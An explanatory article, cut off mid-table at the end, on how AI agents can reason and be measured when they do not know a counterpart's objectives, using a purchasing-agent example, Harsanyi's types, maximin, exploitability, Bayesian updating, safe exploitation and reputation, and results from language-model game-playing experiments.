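# How AI agents behave when they do not know what other agents want

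## What does it mean not to know another agent's intentions?

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses actions to complete a task, such as placing orders, playing a game or answering messages. In a language model agent, those choices are made by a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, often with a memory and software tools. AI agents increasingly trade, negotiate and work with other agents, so their results depend partly on what those agents choose. A counterpart is any other agent whose choices affect the result, whether partner, rival or stranger. Researchers ask how AI agents behave when they do not know what a counterpart wants, including whether they play safe, whether they act at random, and whether the counterpart can exploit their behaviour. The concepts come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

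Suppose a manufacturer uses a purchasing agent to buy machine parts, and the supplier uses its own agent to sell them. The purchasing agent cannot read the supplier's instructions to the selling agent, which may be to win a lasting customer or to get the highest price the buyer will pay. Either way, the selling agent would probably open with the same polite question about quantities, deadline and budget.

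The purchasing agent can *Share* its deadline and budget, so that the seller's agent can put together an offer that fits, or it can *Guard* them and buy at the list price. Suppose Share is worth 4 to the buyer if the seller's agent is friendly (instructed to build a relationship) and 0 if it is hostile (instructed to get as much money as it can from the buyer). Guard is worth 2 in either case.

### Three kinds of ignorance

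The purchasing agent faces *hidden objectives*. It knows what both sides can do but not what the other side is trying to achieve.

A poker player has a different problem, *hidden private information*. Everyone at the table knows that the opponent wants chips, but nobody else can see the opponent's cards. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested this kind of ignorance by having three language models play five small games, including a miniature poker with one hidden card and a dice game built on bluffing. All five games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses, so the models did not have to infer the opponent's aim. Games such as Werewolf, in which some players secretly belong to a killer faction, are a borderline case. A hidden role determines what its holder wants, but the rules list every role, so players know all the possible objectives.

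An agent may also face an *unknown policy*. A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions, given what it has seen, and it can be unknown even when everything else is known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) gives an example in which Ann and Bob each pick one of two options, and both get 1 if their picks fit together and 0 if they do not. Ann knows Bob's payoffs, and he has no private information, but she still cannot tell which option he will pick.

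These three cases call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse because each involves "not knowing what the other one will do". Ann needs a convention or a chance to talk to Bob, and a poker player needs to interpret the betting. The purchasing agent needs some idea of what suppliers have told their agents to do. Talking to those agents may not reveal this, since a hostile seller's agent has good reason to sound friendly.

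The distinction also affects what the experiments can show. Much of the evidence comes from games with cards and known payoffs, partly because those games have answers to check against. Kingston and colleagues chose zero-sum games because a solver can compute good play, along with the probabilities a player should assign to the hidden card if the opponent plays well. Nobody can compute the corresponding probabilities for a seller's agent, because no rule book states how often suppliers give each instruction.

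### Harsanyi's device

Game theorists had made little progress on hidden objectives until the economist John Harsanyi published *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* in three parts in 1967 and 1968. Harsanyi (1967) blamed the slow progress on an infinite regress. The purchasing agent's choice depends on what it believes about the seller's payoffs. It also depends on what it thinks the seller's agent believes about the buyer's payoffs, because a seller's agent that believes the buyer is desperate will press harder. The next step is what the seller's agent believes about that belief, and so on without end. Formally, each later step is a probability distribution over the probability distributions of the step before.

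Harsanyi addressed the regress by replacing the game with one that begins with a lottery. The lottery assigns each player a *type*, which consists of its payoffs and its information about the others. Each player sees only its own type, but all players know the lottery's odds. Knowing the odds stops the regress because players can use conditional probability to work out what each possible type of counterpart would believe, including what it would believe about others' beliefs.

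Harsanyi's own illustration is two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs. Before the first move, two random draws determine each firm's costs and finances, and two more determine how much each firm learns about its rival. Each firm sees the results for its own costs and its own knowledge. Teaching versions, such as the lecture notes *Bayesian Games*, describe this lottery as the move of an extra player called nature, which decides whether a rival has low or high costs. Harsanyi also offered a reading without any lottery, in which each player comes from a large population of mixed types. This is perhaps the more natural picture for software agents, since the purchasing agent meets one of many sellers' agents in a marketplace where some fraction *p* of them are friendly.

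A player's type can include more than its objectives. A player may also be unsure which actions a counterpart has available, and Harsanyi represented this as uncertainty about payoffs by giving an unavailable action a payoff so low that the counterpart would never choose it. The purchasing agent therefore need not distinguish a seller's agent that lacks the authority to give discounts from one whose payoff from giving them is so low that it never would.

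Harsanyi called the original situation a game of *incomplete information*, meaning that some player does not know another player's type. The conversion turns it into a game of *imperfect information*, in which the players know the rules and the odds but have not seen the result of an earlier draw. Formally, a hidden objective is then like a face-down card in poker, so results from card games might carry over directly.

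I would be wrong to lean on that without the condition attached to it, which is shared odds.

*Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* separates consistent games, in which all the players' beliefs derive from one basic distribution, from inconsistent games, in which no such distribution exists. Poker is consistent, because everyone knows what is in the deck. A model that infers hidden cards well has therefore shown that it can reason from given odds. It has shown little about whether it can do the harder half of the purchasing agent's job, which is to come up with the types and the odds. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses a modern version of this framework to study cooperation between agents too far apart to communicate, with a type defined as an agent's values plus its situation. He also assumes a common distribution,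 and lists relaxing that assumption as important future work.

These models mostly leave out uncertainty about another agent's policy. By convention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, players choose optimally given their beliefs, so anyone who learned a counterpart's payoffs would also know what it could rationally do. Real software agents are not guaranteed to choose optimally, so a seller's agent with friendly instructions may still bungle the offer.

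### Playing safe

With types in place, the purchasing agent's problem comes down to one number. Let *p* be its belief that the seller's agent is friendly, a belief being the probability an agent assigns to something it cannot observe. Share then pays 4*p* on average and Guard pays 2, so Share is the better choice only if *p* exceeds one half. The action with the highest expected payoff against a given belief is the *best response* to that belief. (How an agent should revise *p* as messages come in is a separate problem.)

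Whatever the value of *p*, Guard's worst payoff is 2, while Share's is 0. The strategy with the highest worst payoff is called a *maximin strategy*, and it is the formal version of playing safe. Maximin assumes that the opponent will do its worst. The lecture notes *Game Theory (Part 15)* defend this assumption as sensible in a zero-sum game, where hurting the other player is the same as helping oneself. Buying machine parts from a friendly seller is not zero-sum, but a buyer who follows maximin treats every unknown seller as hostile.

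| Policy | Friendly seller | Hostile seller | Average if *p* = 0.9 | Average if *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Share | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Always Guard | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Toss a coin | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |

Guard earns 1.6 less per deal than Share in a market where nine in ten sellers are friendly, and 1.2 more where only two in ten are. So an observer who sees an agent choose Guard cannot judge whether it is too timid without knowing how many sellers it had reason to believe were friendly. Not knowing each seller's intentions also reduces what a buyer can earn. A buyer that could read the sellers' instructions would Share with friendly sellers and Guard against hostile ones, earning 3 on average at *p* = 0.5. A buyer that cannot tell them apart earns 2, whatever its policy.

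Tossing a coin is never the best option. It gives up half of the guarantee, and a pure choice would achieve the same gains with less loss. A hostile seller's agent profits when the buyer Shares, whether or not it predicted that choice.

### Why randomness protects

Matching pennies is a game about predicting the other player. Two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ. Both players know each other's objectives and there are no hidden cards, so each is uncertain only about the other's policy.

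Suppose the matcher shows heads 90% of the time and the opponent knows it. The opponent shows tails every round, so the matcher loses 1 with probability 0.9 and wins 1 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8. A matcher who shows heads half the time averages zero whatever the opponent does. In general, if the matcher shows heads with probability *h* and the opponent with probability *k*, the matcher's average payoff is (2*h* − 1)(2*k* − 1), which is zero for every *k* when *h* = ½.

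A strategy that chooses among actions with set probabilities is a *mixed strategy*. The 50:50 mix is also the maximin strategy in matching pennies, so a player who wants to be safe has to choose randomly. If both players use it, neither can gain by changing alone, so the pair is an *equilibrium*. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) state in *Approximate Exploitability* that equilibrium play and play against the worst-case opponent are equivalent in two-player zero-sum games generally.

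Playing safe also means giving up potential winnings here. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the player who matches 90% of the time wins 0.8 a round on average, while the player who tosses a coin still averages zero.

### Exploitability

The 0.8 that the predictable matcher loses is its *exploitability*: how much a counterpart that knows an agent's policy can gain from it, compared with equilibrium play. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, write it, in slightly different notation, as

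$$\varepsilon(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

Here σ is the agent's policy, τ ranges over everything the counterpart could do, *u* is the agent's average payoff, and *v* is the value of the game, the amount that equilibrium play guarantees. In matching pennies *v* is 0, so the 90% matcher scores 0 − (−0.8) = 0.8, the coin-tosser scores 0, and a matcher who always shows heads scores 1. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines the quantity using the counterpart's payoffs instead, as its best-response payoff minus its equilibrium payoff. The two definitions give the same number in a zero-sum game.

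Some published figures do not follow this convention. Timbers and colleagues average over both players' policies, as do *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library of games, and *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026). If the 90% matcher plays an opponent who tosses a fair coin, the average for the pair is 0.4, although the matcher is as easy to beat as before.

Exploitability measures the worst case, so it can be crude. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line gets the same score as a program that always resigns. In large games, researchers can only estimate exploitability. Hidden objectives raise a more basic difficulty, because the formula needs the counterpart's best response, which nobody can work out without knowing what the counterpart wants. One can assume the worst and do a similar subtraction. Guard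 guarantees 2 and Share can yield 0, so a policy of always sharing risks getting 2 less than Guard guarantees. But that figure assumes a hostile seller, and a market may have very few of them.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Two other games often appear in experiments on AI agents. One is the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player cooperates or defects. With commonly used payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. It is the standard *social dilemma*, a game in which each agent is tempted to act selfishly although all do better by cooperating. In a single round, a player who cares only about its own payoff does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. Defection is also the maximin choice, so an observer cannot tell from a single defection whether the agent was cautious or greedy.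 Learning the counterpart's type would not change the player's best choice. Repeating the game does change it, because the counterpart can then reward or punish. On some accounts, similarity between the agents changes it too. Treutlein describes two agents with identical source code, where each one's choice is strong evidence of the other's, and several decision theories recommend cooperation for that reason.

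In the *stag hunt*, each player goes after either a stag, which takes two hunters to catch, or a hare, which takes one. Suppose the stag is worth 4 to each hunter if both go for it and 0 to one who goes alone, while a hare is worth 2 regardless. These are the same payoffs as for Share and Guard, so the threshold is again one half. But here both hunters know that they both would like the stag, and each is unsure only about what the other will do. There are two equilibria, one where both hunt the stag and one where both hunt hares. If a language model agent chooses the hare, an experimenter learns how it acts when it doesn't know the other player's policy, but not whether it would also guard against a stranger whose instructions it can't read, even though the payoffs are the same.

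### Overlapping descriptions

The labels "cautious", "random" and "exploitable" can overlap because they describe different things: how much an agent risks, how predictable its choices are, and what an informed counterpart could take from it. Flipping a fair coin in matching pennies is both cautious and random. Always choosing Guard is cautious and perfectly predictable, but the predictability does no harm because a hostile seller's agent can't gain from it. Always choosing Share is trusting and exploitable, yet it earns nearly twice as much as Guard in a market where nine in ten sellers are friendly.

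A counterpart can even exploit an agent's caution. Suppose the purchasing agent, to avoid any risk that talks break down, accepts every firm offer worth more to it than the list price. A seller's agent that has noticed this will offer slightly more than 2 each time and keep the rest of the gain.

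## What should an agent do when it cannot see the others' objectives?

The purchasing agent's choice between Share and Guard depended on *p*, the probability that the seller's agent is friendly. The purchasing agent can estimate *p* from what the seller's agent does, ignore *p* and plan for the worst, or take an approach between these two. If the two agents will deal repeatedly, it can also give the seller's agent a reason to behave well. These approaches differ mainly in how much the purchasing agent must know beforehand.

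### Updating a belief

Bayesian play starts from a *prior*, the belief an agent holds before it has seen the counterpart do anything. The agent revises this belief after each observation and plays a best response to the result. Suppose the purchasing agent's prior is one half. It knows from past deals that friendly sellers' agents make a cooperative gesture, such as volunteering their delivery schedule, in 90% of messages, and hostile ones in 30%. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each type by how often that type would do what the agent has just seen, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. After one gesture,

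$$\Pr(\text{friendly}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3} = 0.75$$

After a second gesture, the probability that the other agent is friendly rises to 0.9. Each gesture triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1 to 9:1. A message without a gesture divides the odds by seven, because hostile agents send such messages 70% of the time and friendly ones 10%. After one gesture and one plain message, the probability is therefore 0.3, and the buyer should Guard.

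When half the sellers are friendly, a buyer that waits for two messages and Shares only if both contain a gesture earns 2.72 on average. It would earn 2 without the messages and 3 if it could read the sellers' instructions. The messages therefore give the buyer most of the benefit of reading the instructions, provided that waiting does not reduce its payoff.

The figure of 2.72 also depends on hostile agents behaving as they did in the past. At a gesture rate of 30%, a hostile agent makes two gestures in a row only 9% of the time. If it copies the friendly rate, that rises to 81%, and the buyer hands over its budget each time. The buyer's average then falls to exactly 2, so the messages are worthless. A buyer that knew about the imitation would leave its belief at one half. Gestures remain informative only if hostile agents would lose more than they gain by copying them, which might be true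 of a binding price cap but isn't true of a polite sentence.

AI researchers use the same method with a broader notion of type. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) treats each type as a complete program that takes in the history of play and gives a probability for each action. A type formally includes the counterpart's payoffs, but the agent updates its beliefs using only the action probabilities. The results are therefore mainly about an unknown policy. The agent learns what the counterpart will do, which may not tell it what the counterpart wants.

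They prove that the agent's predictions eventually become arbitrarily accurate if the counterpart's type is fixed, the agent considers the true type, and its prior gives every type some probability. But the agent can predict correctly without knowing the type. In one of their examples, two types both cooperate as long as the agent does. If the agent defects, one type starts to retaliate permanently with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. An agent that always cooperates predicts both perfectly and never learns which it is facing. Similarly, a seller's agent that is loyal looks the same over a hundred small orders as one that would cheat only on a very large order.

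The prior can affect the agent's payoffs even after the agent has learned the other player's type. Albrecht and colleagues tested an agent in 78 games with two players and two actions each, giving it ten possible types for the other player that always included the true one. The agent often found the true type within 3 to 5 rounds. But different priors led to different opening moves, the other player adapted to those moves, and the payoffs could still differ much later. A prior weighted towards types against which the agent could earn a lot gave it consistently higher payoffs than a uniform prior.

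### When the true type is not on the list

Suppose some sellers' agents are instructed to make a gesture in every message until the buyer reveals its budget, and then to charge as much as possible. The buyer has never thought of this type and considers only the two it knows. After ten gestures from such an agent, the buyer wrongly puts the odds in favour of "friendly" at 3¹⁰ to 1, or about 59,000 to 1, and each further gesture makes it more confident.

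Bayes' rule compares the types on the list with each other, so it can't show that all of them are wrong. The survey *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017) makes this point about Bayesian methods generally. Even a model that ends up with all the probability need only have given some probability to what happened. The survey describes an alternative in which the agent tests a single model against the data, without comparing it to other models. If the agent keeps rejecting the model, it switches to a default such as the worst-case strategy. A buyer could use such a test to notice that the seller's agent makes friendly gestures too often. But a truly friendly agent, which makes a gesture in 90% of its messages, would make ten in a row 35% of the time, and the chance of an unbroken run doesn't fall below 5% until the twenty-ninth message. A deceiver that makes gestures at exactly the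 90% rate would pass the test indefinitely.

A wrong list of possible types is sometimes harmless. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the counterpart alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent has to match it once. The agent considers one type that always goes right and another that goes left, right, right. Both are wrong, but they predict "right" in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then. If the only type it considers goes right, left, right, left, it chooses the opposite side every time and never succeeds. The survey also reports that Barrett and colleagues, using a grid game where agents chase a target, found that an agent could do well without the true types on its list if the list included sufficiently similar ones.

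Suppliers can also change their instructions midway. An agent might consider two types, one that always plays A and one that always plays B, while its counterpart switches between them. Once the agent has seen both actions, it has ruled out both types, so both probabilities are zero and its belief is undefined. Albrecht and colleagues consider adding up each type's probabilities over time instead of multiplying them. This handles the switching but produces wrong beliefs in simpler cases. If the counterpart always plays A and the alternative type plays A half the time, the agent's belief in the true type settles at two thirds instead of 1.

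Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters*, make the list more flexible by letting the agent estimate numbers inside each type as it goes, such as the 90% gesture rate. A poor early estimate could permanently rule out the true type if it gave zero probability to something that type does, so they recommend using tiny probabilities instead of zeros. Their method still assumes that the true type is on the list and that only its numbers are unknown.

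Some negotiation research uses Bayes' rule to infer objectives. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* describes a method by Hindriks and Tykhonov (2008) for two parties bargaining over several issues at once. The agent lists possible ways the other side might weigh the issues and updates its belief over them after each bid. This is much closer to the purchasing agent's problem than predicting actions is. However, to keep the list finite, the method assumes that preferences take particular mathematical forms. The inference also depends on the other side bidding in line with what it wants, so it is unreliable when a hostile agent bluffs about its priorities.

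### Planning for the worst

The maximin strategy avoids all these problems because it uses no prior and no list of behaviours. In 2006 Aghassi and Bertsimas extended this kind of reasoning to equilibrium, in what they called robust games. *Distributionally Robust Game Theory* (2015) explains that players in a robust game know only a set in which the payoffs lie, not the probability distribution that generates them, which Harsanyi's players know. In equilibrium, each player's strategy has the highest guaranteed payoff given what the others do.

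In this model the buyer Guards, as it would under maximin. But a robust player is cautious only about payoffs. In the stag hunt the payoffs are certain, so a robust player that expects the other to hunt the stag hunts it too. A maximin player hunts the hare whatever it expects the other to do.

The buyer lost 1.6 per deal by guarding in a market where nine in ten sellers were friendly. It can avoid much of that loss if it knows even roughly how common friendly sellers are. Distributionally robust models handle this case by using a set of possible distributions instead of a single one. A buyer that knows only that between 60% and 80% of sellers are friendly can plan for the worst case, 60%. Share then yields at least 2.4 on average, which is more than Guard yields.

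Partial knowledge of the counterpart's objectives can help in a similar way. *Worst-case control via linear programming* (Zhang and Morsky, 2025) studies an opponent that first secures a minimum payoff for itself and then does as much harm as it can. Securing that minimum rules out some harmful strategies. In the paper's worked example, the maximin strategy guarantees the defender −33.48. A defender that takes the opponent's minimum into account can guarantee −31.73 by moving some weight between two of its actions. But if the opponent is willing to hurt itself without limit, the new strategy guarantees only about −34.1, slightly worse than maximin.

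### Trusting a model part of the way

An agent that has a decent model of its counterpart but does not want to rely on it entirely can keep its prior and plan for an unlucky draw of types. *Risk-Sensitive Bayesian Games for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Policy Uncertainty* (Eriksson, Basu and colleagues, 2022) has the agent maximise its average payoff over only the worst share of cases, a quantity known as conditional value at risk. If nine in ten sellers are friendly and the buyer considers the worst quarter of its deals, 10 of every 25 of those deals are with a hostile seller and 15 with a friendly one. Share averages 2.4 over them, which still beats Guard. If the buyer considers less than the worst fifth, it should Guard. Averaging over all cases is ordinary Bayesian play, while considering only the very worst is maximin over types. The paper's experiments are a poor guide to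 how well the method works, because the reported averages over the worst quarter are often higher than the averages over all cases, which is impossible by definition.

*Restricted Nash response*, which Johanson and colleagues introduced in 2007, lets an agent use a model of its opponent that may be wrong. The agent plans for an opponent that follows the model with probability *q* and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most. Setting *q* to 1 gives a best response to the model, and setting it to 0 gives equilibrium play. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) reports that some values in between make the agent much less exploitable while only slightly reducing its winnings against the modelled opponent.

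Matching pennies offers no such bargain. Suppose the matcher's model is an opponent that shows heads 80% of the time. If the matcher shows heads with probability *h*, where *h* is at least one half, the worst average it can get against the partly free opponent is

$$(2h-1)\,[\,0.6q-(1-q)\,] = (2h-1)(1.6q-1)$$

Below *q* = 0.625 the second factor is negative, so the matcher should toss a coin. Above 0.625 it should show heads every time, winning 0.6 a round if the model is right and losing 1 a round to an opponent that has learned to expect heads. No value of *q* makes it uniquely best to show heads only moderately more often than tails.

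*Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) proves a more general version of this for matching pennies. It compares how far an agent falls short of the best response's payoff when its belief about the opponent is right with the most it can fall short when the belief is wrong. Suppose the agent believes its opponent always shows heads. If it tosses a coin anyway, it falls 1 short if the belief is right and at most 1 short if it is wrong. If it fully trusts the belief, it loses nothing if the belief is right but can fall 2 short if it is wrong. The two shortfalls always add up to at least 2, so reducing the first raises the lowest possible value of the second by the same amount.

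These pennies results concern an unknown policy in a zero-sum game, but two proposals also apply to games that are not zero-sum. *Safe Equilibrium* extends restricted Nash response to these games and to games with several players, with a separate degree of trust for each opponent's model. Damer and Gini's *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* lets the agent combine its confidence in a prediction with a limit on how much it will risk. Either would let the purchasing agent use a forecast of the seller's behaviour without assuming that the seller is an enemy, though the agent would still have to decide how far to trust the forecast.

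### Risking only what the opponent has given away

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) replaced the fixed degree of trust with a risk budget. Its agent exploits an opponent's weaknesses but never lets its expected total fall below what equilibrium play would guarantee. Earlier work had conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (2023). The method relies on *gifts*, mistakes that leave the opponent worse off even while the agent plays its safe strategy. The agent keeps a running total of what it has gained from gifts and risks no more than that amount.

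Suppose the opponent in matching pennies has an extra option, to pass and give the matcher 0.5 whatever the matcher shows. A sensible opponent never passes, so equilibrium play still guarantees an average of 0. If the opponent passes once, the matcher gains 0.5, which becomes its budget for taking risks. In the next round it can show heads with 75% probability, which risks an average loss of 0.5. If the opponent then shows heads, the matcher's expected gain is 0.5, so its budget grows to 1 and it can show heads with certainty in the following round. If the opponent shows tails, the budget falls to 0 and the matcher goes back to tossing a coin. Only expected gains count towards the budget, because the opponent makes no mistake when the matcher wins by a lucky guess.

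Safe exploitation is impossible in ordinary matching pennies, however obvious the opponent's pattern, because the game has no gifts. Even an opponent that always shows heads loses nothing, on average, to an agent that tosses a coin. The agent's budget therefore never rises above zero, and favouring heads at all risks a loss that no earlier gains would offset.

An agent can still decide to accept some risk. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes playing the equilibrium strategy for a set number of rounds, then exploiting the opponent only if a test shows that their play is far from equilibrium. This protects against overreacting to chance patterns, but a clever opponent could fake a weakness and then punish the response. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, acknowledge the danger from deceptive opponents but argue that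 the traditional standard of safety is too strict. Their reason is that nobody can compute an exact equilibrium in large games, so even an agent that isn't trying to exploit anyone is somewhat exploitable. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) is more cautious. It uses only games small enough for a solver to check the whole game tree, and changes the agent's policy only between hands.

The budget idea can still be used when objectives are hidden, because the purchasing agent can track its budget using only its own payoffs. Guard guarantees it 2 per deal. If a seller's agent makes errors in the buyer's favour worth 0.5 on each of four orders, the buyer is 2 ahead of that guarantee. It can then try Share once and still average at least 2 per deal. If the same seller will be there next month, the buyer can also use what it learns from the attempt in later deals.

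### Building a reputation

So far imitation has only hurt the buyer, but in repeated games it can help both sides, as David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed in 1982. They studied a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat a known number of times. If each is certain that the other cares only about its own payoff, standard theory predicts that both will defect in every round. Both will defect in the last round whatever happened before, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the second-to-last round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

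Suppose there is a small chance that the counterpart plays *tit for tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one defects), an agent can compare defecting throughout with cooperating until the counterpart first defects. If the counterpart always defects, the agent that tries cooperation loses 1 point in total. If the counterpart plays tit for tat, cooperation earns 3*N* over *N* rounds and constant defection earns *N* + 4, a difference of 2*N* − 4. At a 5% chance of tit for tat, trying cooperation is better on average once the game has 12 rounds or more, even if the counterpart always defects in the other 95% of cases.

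An ordinary selfish counterpart can work this out too. Defecting early would earn it 5 instead of 3 in that round, but would reveal that it is not playing tit for tat. It would then earn 1 a round when it could have had 3, so with several rounds left it prefers to act like a cooperator. Kreps and colleagues proved that in equilibrium the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the payoffs and the chance of tit for tat, but not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, the players therefore cooperate nearly all the time.

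Here the uncertainty is about the counterpart's type, as in the purchasing agent's case, and it sustains cooperation. But this works only if players think the counterpart might be a type worth imitating. A small chance that the counterpart always defects would not give anyone a reason to cooperate. The payoffs must also be spread over time. A selfish player pretending to be cooperative in the repeated dilemma has to actually cooperate in every round it keeps up the pretense, whereas a seller's agent that makes polite gestures until the buyer reveals its budget gives the buyer nothing before it profits.

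### Which approach suits which situation

For the purchasing agent, the prior often matters less than whether hostile sellers have adapted. If they still make gestures 30% of the time, waiting for two gestures before Sharing beats Guard whenever more than 10% of sellers are friendly, so a buyer who assumes that half are friendly would probably still do well even if that prior is badly wrong. Once hostile sellers imitate friendly ones, the same policy beats Guard only if more than 50% of sellers are friendly. Bayesian play therefore suits markets where the buyer has records of many past deals, and where the sellers' agents either don't know how the buyer decides or can't easily change their behaviour.

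Planning for the worst makes more sense when one mistake would do serious harm, or when the counterpart's gain is the agent's loss. It is also a reasonable fallback when the agent has tested its models and rejected all of them, but it is a poor choice in a mostly friendly market.

A partly trusted model is useful when the agent has good data on a counterpart that might adapt, and when the game lets it give up a little safety for a large gain. Safe exploitation also requires repeated play and an opponent that makes mistakes that lower its own payoff. Reputation works only in a long relationship where each side can see what the other did and recognise the other next time. If a marketplace lets a seller's agent cheat and return under a new name, every deal is effectively a one-off, and the buyer has to rely on its prior or its guarantee.

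## How are caution, randomness and exploitability measured?

An experimenter usually sees only an agent's choices and earnings, and an agent can earn a lot while playing badly. In matching pennies, a matcher that shows heads 90% of the time wins nine rounds in ten against an opponent that always shows heads, but its play is still highly exploitable. In games with dealt cards, the win rate also depends on luck, and Kingston and colleagues point out that poor decisions still win some hands.

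Average cooperation rates don't show why an agent defects. Defection in the prisoner's dilemma can come from fear, greed, or habit, meaning that the agent picks the same option whatever the payoffs. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing the payoffs. If defecting against a cooperator pays 2 instead of 5, a greedy agent no longer has a reason to defect, since mutual cooperation pays 3. A fearful agent still does, because a lone cooperator gets 0. Also raising that 0 to 2 makes cooperation better whatever the other player does, so an agent that still defects is acting from habit or has misread the payoffs. Both players know the payoffs in every version, so a fearful agent is unsure only of what the other player will do. The test therefore doesn't show how the agent would treat a player whose aims it doesn't know.

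### A scale for caution

Zhang and Morsky measure caution by taking the lowest average payoff a strategy can yield and placing it between the worst payoff in the game and the maximin guarantee. They call the result risk aversion. In the notation used earlier for exploitability, it is

$$c(\sigma) = \frac{\min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau) - m}{v - m}$$

where *m* is the worst payoff in the game and *v* is the payoff that the maximin strategy guarantees. For the purchasing agent, *m* is 0 and *v* is 2. Always choosing Share can yield 0, so it scores 0. Always choosing Guard yields 2 at worst and scores 1. A buyer that tosses a fair coin between them averages 1 against a hostile seller and scores 0.5.

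The scale can also describe the minimum score a player will accept from a strategy. In Zhang and Morsky's worked example, the malicious opponent accepts any strategy that scores at least 0.22. Its worst possible payoff is −77 and its maximin guarantee is 28, so it requires an average payoff of at least about −53.9 before it tries to harm the other player.

In a zero-sum game, the scale gives the same information as exploitability. In matching pennies, always showing heads scores 0, showing heads 90% of the time scores 0.2 and tossing a coin scores 1. Each score is 1 minus the exploitability. When objectives are hidden, an experimenter can still compute *c* for the purchasing agent, because it requires only that agent's own payoffs. Exploitability also requires the seller's best response, which depends on what the seller wants.

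A high score doesn't show that an agent was trying to be safe, since a greedy defector in the prisoner's dilemma also scores 1. Scores from different games are also hard to compare, because adding an option that no sensible player would choose can change them. If the buyer could sign a blank order and risk losing 18, for example, *m* would fall to −18 and the score for Share would rise from 0 to 18/20, or 0.9. The formula divides by zero when the worst payoff equals the maximin guarantee, but caution doesn't apply in such a game because every strategy guarantees the same payoff.

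### Randomness

A test of randomness has to check whether earlier rounds predict an agent's next choice, because counting how often it picks each action misses patterns in their order. An agent that alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but an opponent that spots the pattern wins every round. Short records contain patterns by chance, so a sound test of exploitability looks for a pattern in one part of the record and checks whether an opponent could win by using it in another part.

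A language model's temperature setting affects any such test. The model gives each possible next word a probability. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word, so the same prompt should produce the same answer each time, and the model can't play a mixed strategy across repeated runs. At higher temperatures it sometimes picks less likely words, so its choices may vary without any strategic reason. If a model chooses Guard in 50 of 100 runs, that rate depends on both the model and its temperature.

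### Scoring each decision

Kuhn poker is a miniature poker game, small enough for an experimenter to score every decision. The deck has a king, a queen and a jack. Ann and Bob each put 1 into the pot and get one card, and the third card stays face down. Ann either checks, which adds nothing, or bets 1. If she bets, Bob either calls by matching the bet or folds and gives up the pot. If she checks, Bob can check or bet, and if he bets, Ann must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

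Suppose Ann holds the queen, checks, and sees Bob bet. Before the bet, he was equally likely to have the king or the jack. In equilibrium Bob always bets the king here and bluffs with the jack one time in three, so by Bayes' rule the probability that he has the king is 3/4. Kingston and colleagues use the term *equilibrium posterior* for a probability calculated by assuming that the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy. They compare it with a model's stated belief using *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no outcome has positive probability in both. If Ann says the two cards are equally likely, her distance is (|0.5 − 0.75| + |0.5 − 0.25|) / 2 = 0.25.

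Her action can also be wrong if it doesn't fit her stated belief, whatever Bob was holding. At even odds, calling wins or loses 2 and averages 0, while folding always loses 1. The best response to her stated belief is therefore to call, and folding would be inconsistent with it.

Kingston and colleagues collected both kinds of score for three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407). The models played Kuhn poker; Leduc poker, which adds a shared card and a further round of betting; Goofspiel, a game of simultaneous bids; Liar's Dice; and Dark Hex, a board game in which players can't see each other's stones. In each game they faced four opponents: one that always bets, one trained by self-play, one that plays close to equilibrium, and one that infers what it can about the hidden state and plays a best response. (In Goofspiel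 and Dark Hex, the inferring opponent fell back on a fixed policy.) This gave 60 combinations of model, game and opponent. In the main runs, at temperature 0 and with no memory between hands, the models made about 1.2 million decisions. After each action, the researchers asked the model what it believed about the hidden state, using a separate request that didn't reveal the action.

The researchers scored eight properties:

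| Property | What it asks | Result in the main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance | Does play stay the same when the options have new names or a new order? | Reversing the order changed 19% to 27% of decisions |
| Adaptivity | Does play improve over many hands? | Needs memory; no clear reading even with it |
| Randomisation | Does the action lose less than random play would? | Yes in 37 of 60 match-ups, no in 9, unclear in the rest |
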